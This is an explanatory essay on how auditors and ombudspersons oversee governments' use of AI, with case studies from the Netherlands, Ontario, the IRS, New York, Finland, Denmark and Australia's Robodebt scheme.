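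In the law article *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) uses the term "values laundering" for hiding a moral or political choice behind the apparent neutrality of an algorithm. He separates decisions that apply fairly definite criteria to many individual cases, such as benefit claims, from trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree even when they agree on the science. He expects AI to help a great deal with the first kind. He thinks it should only set out the options for the second, because no technical system can supply democratic consent.

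A risk score falls on both sides of Caputo's line. The law may define precisely who is entitled to a benefit but not how many entitled people the city may delay to find those who aren't. Caputo's warning is about AI systems, though he notes that critics have made a similar charge against scientific advisers. It also applies to auditors, who launder a value when they call an error rate "within acceptable limits" if no elected body ever accepted those limits.

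Experts can exclude other people from politics without bad intentions. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 conference paper, Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's word "subpolitics" for politics inside a closed circle. His examples are technical standards bodies, communities of data scientists, professional campaign groups and the conference where he presented the paper. People in these circles settle their differences with shared methods and standards of evidence, so they leave out anyone without the right qualifications.

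Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* reports that some political scientists blame unelected bodies for strengthening populists. Voigt argues that these bodies differ too much to be judged as a group, which seems right, since a central bank that sets interest rates and an auditor who publishes a report have very different amounts of power.

### How many wrongly flagged people are too many?

The replies to these objections are easier to judge with a particular auditor in mind. In the earlier example, the city had 1,000 benefit applications. If it chose the wide threshold, it would flag 300 people, 255 of them wrongly, and an auditor would have to say something about those 255 people.

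The auditor can publish her findings but leaves the decision to the council. Loi and Spielkamp explain how this could amount to control by the public, which acts through its legislators, courts and auditors, each with a different power over the administration. A law gives the auditor the right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and courts can punish those who refuse. Loi and Spielkamp add that auditors must themselves be accountable, and note that financial auditing systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly".

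This mostly answers the charge that auditors govern. It does less about laundering, because the auditor still has to choose her words and figures. The threshold sounds strict if she writes that the city flags 26.8% of sound applications and absurd if she writes that 85% of its flags are wrong, though both are true. She would do better to print both figures, alongside the results for the narrow threshold, and to avoid calling either threshold excessive.

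**Legislators can change the mandate.** Suppose the council has set a limit of one in ten sound applications wrongly flagged, or 95 people, and the auditor reports a breach. The council could raise the limit to three in ten, or 285 people, and the city could carry on as before. The auditor would then have no grounds for complaint, so elected politicians would still be in charge, at least on this point.

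But a limit that the council can drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient is a weak commitment, and commitment was Majone's reason for having independent bodies. A sensible compromise is to let the council change the limit only by a public vote, with notice, so that it has to defend the change. Even then, Pettit's worry about majorities applies to the 255, who are a minority. The council may also leave its power to revise unused, as the Dutch parliament did for years with the hardship clause.

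**The council chooses the standard and the auditor checks whether it is met.** This is the strongest of the replies, and it fits Tucker's conditions. The council sets a limit of one in ten, and the auditor counts. But counting can involve a choice too. Suppose that 200 of the 950 applications without serious errors contain a trivial slip, such as an old telephone number, and that the model tends to pick these out. The result then depends on whether applications with trivial slips count as "sound".

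| | No serious error | No error at all |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applications | 950 | 750 |
| Sound applications flagged | 255 | 70 |
| Share flagged | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| Limit of one in ten | Broken | Kept |

If the auditor picks a definition of fairness without saying so, she has decided for herself whether the city broke its promise. She can avoid this by publishing the results under both definitions and asking the council which one it meant. The law already answers some questions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that only particular measures of fairness may satisfy equality legislation, and in that case the auditor can apply the law as it stands.

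Caputo's own proposal has the same problem at a higher level. Under "deference to audit", courts would defer more to agencies that had tested their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a good reason to run the tests, but whoever wrote the standards would be making the value choices. If a committee of specialists wrote them, those choices would again be made inside Beck's closed circle.

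If the council has never set a limit, the auditor has nothing to check against. She can still report, as a finding of fact, that the city has been delaying 255 people without any elected body having decided that this was acceptable. Her report puts the decision before the people who ought to make it. On this account, she can't set the limit herself, so nothing may change for the 255 people while the council decides.

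### A separate control arm

Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants overseers who can do more than report. He argues that for a democracy to control its government's AI, the public must know about the systems, laws made by elected legislators must govern them, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. An agency would need a specific legal power to use predictive technology, with some allowance for how much a system matters, and couldn't buy it the way it buys word-processing software.

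He takes the idea of a supervising authority from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who proposed a constitution with five powers. One was a "control" power, separate from the legislature and the executive, which could impeach and censure officials, carry out audits and order corrections. Taiwan adopted part of this model. Sun thought legislators would censure officials too often if the president came from a rival party, and otherwise might not censure them at all. Dutch governing parties had a similar reason to hold back over the benefits scandal.

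For AI, Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a body that could stop a system, restrict its use or require changes to it "within fixed parameters". Much depends on those parameters. If the law lets a system flag at most one sound application in ten, the body can order the city to raise its threshold and will be enforcing a decision that legislators made. If the law sets no limit, the body giving that order decides for itself how much an honest person's time is worth, and with more force than any auditor's report. Pettit, in *Dispersing Power within the State*, also considers the objection that dividing power creates too many vetoes and so causes gridlock. He thinks the objection fails, but it is more serious for a body that can switch systems off than for an auditor who publishes figures.

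Sun wanted voters to elect the control body, which would give it its own mandate. Elections would also expose its members to the pressures that Pettit wanted to escape, because candidates could seek votes by campaigning against benefit cheats. Taiwan did not keep the elections. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that most countries won't rewrite their constitutions for AI, and suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause.

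In the United States, even that kind of protection has become harder to secure. Caputo reports that on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Majone had mentioned this protection in 1996 to show how modest the independence of American regulators was. Caputo reads the ruling as an attempt to make clear to the public who is responsible for what the government does. He agrees that the public has lost track of this, but thinks the Court's remedy will leave the government less able to deal with complicated problems, including advanced AI.

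## What can auditors find out about government AI, and what changes afterwards?

Most auditors can't give orders, so their influence over government AI depends on how much they can learn about a system and whether the agency or the politicians above it act on their report.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor's mandate is the legal authority to examine certain bodies and demand their records. The Auditor General of Ontario heads an independent office of the provincial legislature, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Private suppliers usually fall outside the mandate, so a contract that keeps test results from councillors may also keep them from the auditor.

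The auditor then needs an inventory of the systems in use, and there often isn't a reliable one. A 2024 review of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported by Shaw of the tax news service Checkpoint News, found 68 AI projects and an agency that struggled to keep its list complete. By June 2025 the list had 126 entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of these were missing from the public version because they were too sensitive or counted as research. New York State asked its agencies to report AI that "directly impacts the public", but only 13 of roughly 100 had reported any, according to Zou's *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026). An agency that interprets "directly" narrowly can leave a system off the list, and an auditor who picks cases from that list will not examine it.

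The auditor also needs criteria, meaning a standard that the agency knew about beforehand, such as a law, a directive or a published framework. Otherwise the agency can fairly object that she made up the rules afterwards.

An auditor's access determines what she can test. From documents and interviews, she can learn whether an agency tested its system and what it did about the results. With case records, she can calculate outcomes herself, such as the share of valid applications the system flagged in each neighbourhood. With a working copy of the model, she can compare the scores of invented applicants who differ only in age or language.

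Some outcomes are never recorded. Under the narrow threshold in the earlier example, nobody checks 900 of the 1,000 benefit applications, and these contain the 15 errors that the model missed. To estimate that number, the auditor has to ask staff to check a random sample. A sample of 180 would contain three errors on average, but it could easily contain one or five, giving an estimate of 5 or 25 in total. A precise estimate would take far more staff time.

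The auditor sends a draft report to the agency, which can correct mistakes and say whether it accepts each recommendation. The published report usually includes these replies. Some audit offices check later what the agency did. Ontario's checks after two years and again after five, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank.

### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's supreme audit institution, published its criteria for algorithms in 2021, before it applied them to particular systems. An organisation has to show who is responsible for the algorithm, that the model and its data are sound, that it complies with privacy law, and that ordinary IT controls such as access rights work. Ethical questions, including bias, are part of all four areas.

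In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that affected citizens or businesses against a set of basic requirements. Three met them all and six did not.

The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. A migration department at the Ministry of Justice and Security and the National Office for Identity Data had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on responsibilities with the supplier. The identity office also could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. These are mostly management failures, which an auditor can establish without analysing a model's inner workings. A pass therefore shows that an organisation had its algorithm under control, but is weaker evidence that the algorithm treated people fairly.

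Two years after its audit of nine algorithms, the Court published *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), which found 433 AI systems, in use or on trial, at 70 government organisations. Only about 5% of them appeared in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

### Rotterdam's welfare score

Rotterdam's Court of Audit examined the city's use of algorithms in 2021. One algorithm gave risk scores to the city's welfare recipients, about 30,000 people, and staff used the scores to decide whom to investigate. The auditors warned that the scores could be biased. Even if a model doesn't use nationality, a characteristic such as command of Dutch can stand in for ethnic background.

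The city stopped using the score before the end of the year. The auditors' warning was one reason. Another was that the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal that January, and Dutch cities wanted to avoid scandals of their own. The city acted without waiting for anyone to measure the bias.

Journalists outside government later made the measurement. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, which had obtained the model and its training data, ran the model and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

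### Ontario: websites, faces and doctors' notes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, covers January to November 2025, when the province was moving quickly to adopt AI. The audit's main criteria were leading practice elsewhere and the province's own AI directive, which requires AI to be safe, transparent and non-discriminatory.

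The first part concerned office staff. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites on government devices. A Microsoft security tool that rates websites from zero to ten gave 244 of them a score of five or lower, which the auditors treated as unsafe. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for about 6% of staff use of such sites. A training course on responsible AI had been available since January 2024, and 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed it. The ministry did not record what staff uploaded, so the auditors could show that personal data was at risk but not whether any had been leaked.

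The second part concerned a service that will use facial recognition to check people's identity before they use government services online. The directive requires tests on people who represent the population. The supplier had tested 214 people, a group it called "too small". A second test, of whether the system could detect fakes, covered only two age bands.

If the 214 people were split evenly into ten demographic groups, each group would have about 21 people. A system that wrongly rejects 13% of the people in one group would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of accepting all 21, so even a perfect result for that group wouldn't rule out a serious problem. The ministry had not challenged the tests and, at the time of the audit, had no plan to run better ones.

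The third part looked at "AI scribes", software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers that doctors may choose from. It tested all the suppliers' systems on the same two recordings of simulated appointments and asked medical professionals to assess the notes. Every approved system made mistakes. Twelve of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy, and 17 missed key details of a patient's mental health in at least one test.

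Suppliers with these results qualified because of the way Supply Ontario added up the points.

| Criterion | Points available | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% |

A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum score on any single criterion. It could have scored zero on all of accuracy, bias and system security and still earned up to 437. Like the threshold in a fraud model, these weights reflect a judgement about values. A supplier's local presence counted for more than seven times as much as accurate medical notes, a weighting that few voters would choose and that was set without any public debate.

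The government's defence was that the errors came from trials before purchase, not from use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The C.D. Howe Institute called the errors a manageable risk as long as purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. Doctors had guidance to review the notes but didn't have to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended that the software make them confirm it. Green's survey gives reason to doubt this kind of safeguard.

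The ministry responsible for AI accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. Supply Ontario accepted four of its five and partly accepted the other. The ministry also said it had since blocked high-risk websites and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. The auditors have not verified these claims and will look at them in their two-year follow-up.

### Two American audits

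Auditors who have no ready-made criteria can develop them with experts, as GAO did in its March 2026 audit of privacy guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to govern their AI. To judge this guidance, GAO asked a panel of experts to name the privacy risks and difficulties that agencies face. The panel named 13 challenges, according to the Institute for Law & AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is separate from its report on the IRS, compared the guidance with ten of them.

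OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges, the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of extending privacy protections to many systems at once. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, lists the other eight as partially addressed, including how to audit a model that contains sensitive information and how to separate sensitive data from other data. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO lists both recommendations as open. Four months later, MeriTalk quoted a GAO director, Marisol Cruz Cain, calling OMB's guidance "very lagging".

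The agency never agreed to the experts' list and could dispute it, which weakens the design. The audit also compared one document with another, so it can't show whether any agency mishandled anyone's data.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog inside the Treasury that audits the IRS, had firmer criteria to audit against. An April 2025 OMB memo gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including documented impact assessments. In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five high-impact systems that help select tax cases for staff to work on. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Four had no records of data quality tests.

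Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data. They may well have, but without records nobody can confirm or repeat the checks. The data gave some reason for concern, because all five systems drew on a data warehouse whose web page advised users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

The IRS accepted both recommendations. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the agency told TIGTA it had already acted on the one about data. It promised to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The memo requires agencies to stop using AI that doesn't meet its requirements, but these systems were already deployed. By then the IRS had 225 AI uses on its list, so the audit had closely examined about one in 45.

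### New York City, three years on

The New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audits New York City as well as the state. His 2023 audit of the city's use of AI covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies, including those for police, schools, children's services and buildings. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". Agencies had to report some uses of AI every year but had no rules on how to use it.

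The audit made three recommendations to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the comptroller rated all three "partially implemented" as of April. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) and Smart Cities Dive describe what the city had and hadn't done.

- Adopt a unified framework for AI. The city had written definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. It still lacked consistent standards, and agencies did not agree on what counts as AI.
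- Identify the gaps in existing policies. The city had started to develop a process for assessing the risks of AI tools, but the process was unfinished and agencies took part on a "consultative or voluntary basis".
- Put policies in place that create an effective governance structure. This recommendation had made the least progress. The city had no requirements for approving a tool, no procedures for ensuring data quality or for monitoring accuracy and bias, and no definition of acceptable use. It also lacked a complete inventory and a formal way for the public to raise concerns.

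The city pointed out that its annual report in March documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but agencies report their own tools, so the list may still be incomplete. The city council has since ordered that a new office be set up by June to examine agencies' algorithms and handle complaints.

Timing limited this audit as much as anything. Its evidence ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the follow-up, city agencies were dealing with a kind of AI that hardly any of them could have used during the audited period.

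### Late, and often about paperwork

GAO's audit of AI at the IRS, the source of the inventory figures above, ran from April 2024 to March 2026. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) reports that the IRS's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI. The technology chief's AI team lost half its staff and paused or stopped supporting ten of its eleven projects. An official said that the agency might shelve a model that picks tax returns for examination, because it might no longer have the staff to examine them. GAO could report these losses only because its audit continued until after the cuts.

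A slow audit can still be useful if the problem lasts. The gaps in New York City's rules were still there three years later, and the Ontario scoring sheet could shape the next purchase if nobody changed it. Delay does more damage when people are harmed quickly, as when the Dutch tax office stopped 232 families' payments all at once.

The September audit of the IRS, GAO's privacy audit and much of the New York work looked at documents, but auditors can also examine what a system does. TIGTA's June 2026 audit of IRS chat services examined what the chatbot told taxpayers who owed money. MeriTalk's *TIGTA Finds IRS Chat Applications Lack Performance Controls, Reliable Data* reports that 29 of its responses lacked sufficient information, and that 44 keyword searches produced an inadequate answer or none that the system recognised. The chatbot also asked users two survey questions and thanked them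 for helping to improve the service, but officials admitted that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. A May 2025 TIGTA audit set out to determine how effective the IRS's models were at selecting returns (TIGTA, 2025).

New York City's elected comptroller, a different official from the state's, has also measured the effects of government AI. According to the comptroller's own summary of the office's achievements, an audit of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police, found that it identified actual shootings only 13% of the time. The office's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concluded that the city's chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

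Both findings are easier for a voter to understand than a missing impact assessment. They are also easier to get, because a shooting either happened or didn't. It is much harder to establish whether a tax model picks the right returns, since nobody examines most of the returns it leaves out. An auditor has to design a test to find out, and few audit offices have many people who can do that. Twelve European audit institutions jointly examined their governments' readiness for AI. In the foreword to EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), Israel's State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, wrote that such institutions need the skills, methods and tools to audit AI.

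Document checks are still useful because they are cheap enough to cover many systems, and a missing test is a good reason to investigate further. A warning was enough for Rotterdam to end its system.

### How many recommendations do agencies carry out?

GAO has the best long-run figures on whether agencies follow audit recommendations. It checks after four years, and in the early 2020s it found that agencies had carried out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations on all subjects. No comparable figure exists for AI, where most recommendations are too recent. Five audits that have both a count of recommendations and a response or follow-up give an early picture.

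| Audit | Recommendations | Agency's reply | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2023 | 3 | Not reported | Auditor found all three partly carried out in 2026 |
| Federal privacy guidance, March 2026 | 2 | No comment | Both open |
| Ontario, May 2026 | 10 | Nine accepted, one partly | Auditor has yet to check |
| IRS chat services, June 2026 | 9 | All accepted | No follow-up reported |
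| IRS high-impact AI, September 2026 | 2 | Both accepted | IRS reports one done, the other due in November |

Agencies fully accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations from 2026, but auditors have not confirmed that any are complete. Several are only weeks or months old, so this does not indicate failure, but for most AI audits so far, the only available result is the agency's acceptance. Enough time has passed to judge results only in the New York City case, where three years produced three partial results.

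An agency can easily accept a recommendation, and many recommendations ask for documents that it can produce without changing how a system treats anyone. Even a count of completed recommendations may therefore overstate the effect of audits on the public. The count can also understate that effect, because it leaves out any problems an agency fixes before an expected audit.

An audit does not necessarily slow a government's adoption of AI. In April 2025 DiNapoli published an audit of four New York State agencies and found that the state's AI policy gave agencies too little guidance to meet the policy's expectations. He called the audit "a wake-up call". A year later, the governor extended an AI assistant from a pilot of 1,200 people to the whole state workforce of more than 100,000 (Sofi, 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*).

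## What can ombudspersons do for people harmed by government AI?

An ombudsperson handles complaints from individuals for free and can ask an agency to apologise, pay compensation or change a rule. Someone whose benefit stopped because of a faulty score could complain to an ombudsperson, but she would first have to know that something had gone wrong. Auditors, by contrast, choose which systems to examine and don't have to answer individual taxpayers.

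### From complaint to recommendation

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examines complaints about the institutions of the European Union. The European Parliament elected her, and the EU treaties guarantee her independence. One of her recent cases involved a Polish company that had applied for EU funding for innovative firms, in a round that closed in November 2023. The company received no money and suspected that the outside experts who judged its proposal had used AI to prepare their reviews.

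An ombudsperson normally gives the agency the first chance to put things right. Here the agency investigated and found that some experts had used AI systems to edit their reviews and research background information. The company still thought the evaluation was unfair, and it feared that the experts had given its business secrets to an outside AI company by uploading parts of the proposal. It wanted compensation and clearer rules.

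According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)* (2026), the company complained on 14 October 2025, and Anjinho opened an inquiry into part of the complaint on 4 February 2026. The inquiry covered the rules on experts' use of AI and included the European Commission, which had written some of them. Anjinho declined to examine the evaluation itself or the claim for compensation, because the agency had explained its decision clearly and reasonably.

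In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman asked for the agency's correspondence with the experts and put seven questions to the two bodies. She asked, for example, whether experts had to disclose that they had used AI, and whether the agency ever checked without a complaint. She gave her decision on 30 October. *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises it as a request to strengthen accountability and transparency when outside experts use AI.

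The company waited a year and got neither money nor a new evaluation. Future applicants may gain more. If the agency records what an expert used AI for, an unsuccessful applicant can cite that record as evidence, whereas this company could only argue that the AI might have affected the result.

### What one complaint can't reveal

Unlike the Polish company, most people flagged by a risk score don't know enough to be suspicious. In the example of the city with 1,000 benefit applications, the wide threshold wrongly flagged 255 people. If one in fifty of them complained, the ombudsperson would receive five letters about a slow payment. Each file would show a routine request for documents, some weeks of waiting and then the payment. She might get the city to apologize to all five people without learning that a score caused the delays, and the other 250 would get no help from her.

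In the Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam's *Letter of Concern* (2026), Munish Ramlal, the ombudsperson for the Amsterdam region, tells colleagues in other countries that people complain about repeated algorithmic checks, or about a chatbot's wrong answers that the government fails to correct, but rarely about digitalisation itself. He worries that ombudspersons react too late, and he has drafted shared principles for them to discuss.

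Complaint handling also rests on the assumption that most mistakes are isolated. If a tired official misreads a form, correcting that one decision may be enough. Software applies the same mistake to everyone in the same position, so a remedy for one person can leave thousands of identical cases untouched. An ombudsperson who traces a complaint back to the rule that caused it can help all of them at once. The Dutch National Ombudsman did some of this in 2017, when one lawyer's complaint led to a report on 232 families.

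Organisations can also complain on behalf of people who don't know that they have a grievance. A civil society group complained to the European Ombudsman about the technical standards for AI that the Commission had asked two private standards bodies to write. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, these bodies don't have to name the people who work on the standards and don't publish the minutes of their meetings. The group also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. This resembles the closed circle of specialists that Beck called subpolitics. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about the work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

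### Inquiries without a complainant

In an own-initiative inquiry, an ombudsperson can ask an agency about every case a system has handled, or about a system that hasn't yet harmed anybody.

The council of Humppila, a Finnish municipality of about 2,000 people that is short of money, recently abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director. The new municipal manager, Minna Ylikännö, proposed the change, which provided €150,000 of the savings the municipality needed, or about €75 per resident. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus (*Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä*), Ylikännö says AI now helps do both directors' work.

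People still do much of the work. Argumenty i Fakty's *В Финляндии мэр передала ИИ часть задач двух чиновников*, which relays an article in the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*, reports that Ylikännö took over the administrative duties herself and divided the technical director's tasks among several employees. She uses AI to draft decisions, contracts and tender documents. She used it to write the annexes to the municipality's administrative rules in a day, which she thought would otherwise have taken all autumn. She had decided to cut managers and keep teachers and daycare staff, and the municipality said its main aim was to protect services.

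In September 2026, a little over a week after the newspaper's article, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo opened an inquiry on her own initiative. She wants to know which tasks the municipality of Humppila has given to AI, how it makes sure that decisions are lawful and cases are handled properly, and how AI affects officials' responsibilities. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) stresses that she doesn't suspect misconduct. She is interested in these uses of AI, and Humppila offers one of the first practical examples.

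The question about responsibility is the hardest. Finnish officials are legally responsible for what they do in office, and Ylikännö presumably remains responsible for a decision that she drafted with AI. But there are now two fewer directors who might notice a mistake in the draft. Lindroos-Hovinheimo's conclusions were still to come when Maaseudun Tulevaisuus reported on the inquiry. The newspaper expects them to set an important precedent because other authorities also want to use more AI.

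Her office, the office of the Parliamentary Ombudsman (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia), has already stated in a decision on a 2018 case that Finland's constitution requires a precise law for automated decisions. The law should make clear how cases are selected for automation and how the public can find out about the algorithms. In June 2026 the government proposed a law that would let authorities use generative AI to advise the public. Current law allows only answers that a person has written in advance, according to Dawn.fi's *Lakimuutos tulossa* (2026). Under the bill, an authority would first have to assess the risk of errors and discrimination and name officials who are legally responsible for the system, and people would keep their right to advice from a human. But the bill covers only advice, so it would leave open most of what Lindroos-Hovinheimo has asked about Humppila's drafting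 of decisions.

The Danish Ombudsman started with several municipalities at once. In August 2026 he wrote to Copenhagen, Aarhus, Odense, Esbjerg, Glostrup and Hillerød, and to the ministry for digital affairs. The Danish Ombudsman's *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026) lists what he asked about:

- chatbots and voicebots that members of the public may deal with directly, and tools that support staff in handling cases
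- how municipalities keep to their ordinary legal duties when they use these models, including the duties to give guidance, take notes and remain impartial
- any use of other AI tools, including commercial language models
- any cases the municipalities know of in which AI caused problems

The duty to take notes may matter a lot, because if a voicebot gives someone bad advice over the phone and keeps no record, that person will have only their own account to support a later complaint. So far the letters have produced no findings or criticism. The Ombudsman will use the replies in further work on AI, which he has made a priority for the coming years. He is in effect drawing up the inventory that auditors often find missing, though for only six of Denmark's 98 municipalities. He also has to rely on them to report their own problems.

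An ombudsperson can also step in before a system is in use. In 2024 the European Ombudsman's office asked the Commission about its use of AI, including three systems still in development or procurement. One of them was to summarise hundreds of thousands of public comments on proposed laws and judge how the writers felt about them, according to the European Ombudsman. The office proposed training for the civil servants who oversee AI, and procedures that encourage them to depart from a system's suggestion in specific situations. It also asked the Commission to consider consulting the public before adopting powerful new tools. Much of this relies on the human check that Green found unreliable, but staff would at least know they were allowed to disagree with the system.

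Some ombudspersons lack the legal power to monitor AI systems. Vesti.bg's *Омбудсманът* reports that Bulgaria's ombudsperson, Velislava Delcheva, told reporters her institution is expected to do this under European law, but no Bulgarian law yet gives her the necessary powers. Latvia already has such rules. BNT's *Омбудсманът ще следи за дискриминация при използването на изкуствен интелект* quotes the Latvian ombudsperson, Karina Palkova, who checks whether hospitals that use AI still give priority to small children, pregnant women and people with disabilities.

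### Robodebt

Own-initiative inquiries can also go wrong, and Australia provides the most expensive example. The scheme known as Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

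Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the whole year gave her A$1,000 in each of them, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000, and the department billed her for benefits she had been fully entitled to. People in her position had to find payslips, sometimes from years earlier, to show that they did not owe the money.

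The department put the process online in 2016 and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year. Complaints surged. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative in early 2017 and published a report that April.

The report criticised confusing letters, poor planning and a lack of help for people who couldn't manage the online system. The department accepted all eight recommendations. But the Ombudsman's office accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and it did not settle whether the law allowed averaging at all. Ministers and officials later cited the report in defence of the scheme. The government did not give up debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, when a woman was challenging hers in the Federal Court. That court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76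 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind didn't fit the law. The commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during the 2017 investigation. It was also troubled by how much officials had been able to influence the wording of the Ombudsman's report. It recommended that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and that the office keep a log of its dealings with any agency it is investigating.

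The Ombudsman's office mostly examined how the department was running Robodebt, when the more important question was whether the scheme was legal. Secrecy towards the public and slowness don't explain this failure, since people knew about their debts and complained in large numbers, and the Ombudsman reported within months. The office would probably have done less damage by publishing nothing, because without its report the government would have had a harder time presenting Robodebt as basically sound.

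The office later investigated another automated system and did ask about the law. Australian job seekers can lose their benefits if they repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that an official had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody updated the software. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The department responsible took about ten months to stop the cancellations after discovering the problem. Amsterdam's civil servants had described the same weakness in their own city.

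### More complaints for the same staff

The staff who open these inquiries also have to handle incoming complaints. The European Ombudsman received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. It opened 492 inquiries, 19% more than in 2024. The Brussels Times puts the staff at around 75 and reports Anjinho's warning that there is a limit to how much better internal processes can help.

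On these figures, the office opened about 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints in 2024 and about 14 in 2025. The drop doesn't prove that it turned away people with good cases. Part of the growth in complaints comes from chatbots that suggest the Ombudsman to people with a problem involving the EU, and some of them may be sending people whose problems the office has no power to examine. Greater public awareness may also have contributed.

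Chatbots help people write complaints too. Delcheva's staff in Bulgaria now receive AI-written letters of seven or eight pages that raise so many questions that finding the actual problem takes extra time. In Britain, a study by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab found that one in six respondents who had been in a legal dispute had used a chatbot. Malik (2026), in *An AI chatbot can explain your rights*, notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbots had helped to resolve anything. She is more hopeful about tools built for the purpose, such as Australia's Hear Me Out, which directs people to the right complaints body and helps them prepare the documents. Its pilot assisted more than 400 complaints.

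This could help oversight, because an ombudsperson would be more likely to notice a pattern if more of the 255 wrongly flagged people wrote in. She would need staff to look for it, though, and own-initiative investigations are easy to postpone when complaints are waiting. The European Ombudsman doesn't let AI decide whether a complaint is admissible or which complaints come first, even though this could save time. That seems wise for an office that may have to judge risk scores used by other agencies.

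### Advice that agencies can refuse

Agencies may legally ignore the recommendations of most ombudspersons, but they often follow them. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* describes the acceptance rate for the European Ombudsman's proposals as high.

How often institutions accept an ombudsperson's proposals depends on what the ombudsperson asks for. Many of the successes in the European Ombudsman's annual report concern access to documents. For example, the EU's asylum agency had released two of 76 documents about migrant facilities in Cyprus, and it released 64 more during an inquiry. The Commission was much less willing to speed up its decisions on dangerous chemicals. It did not act on the recommendation to review its procedures, and it refused to promptly dismiss incomplete applications, a step that would have stopped the companies that filed them from using the substances.

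Anjinho's 2026 requests on AI mostly ask for better records and more openness, which makes them easier to meet. The Commission may well agree to them. After she criticized it for rushing through several legislative proposals, it accepted that it should record and explain any future departure from its own rules. Records of AI use would make future complaints easier to investigate, but they wouldn't by themselves make any evaluation fairer.

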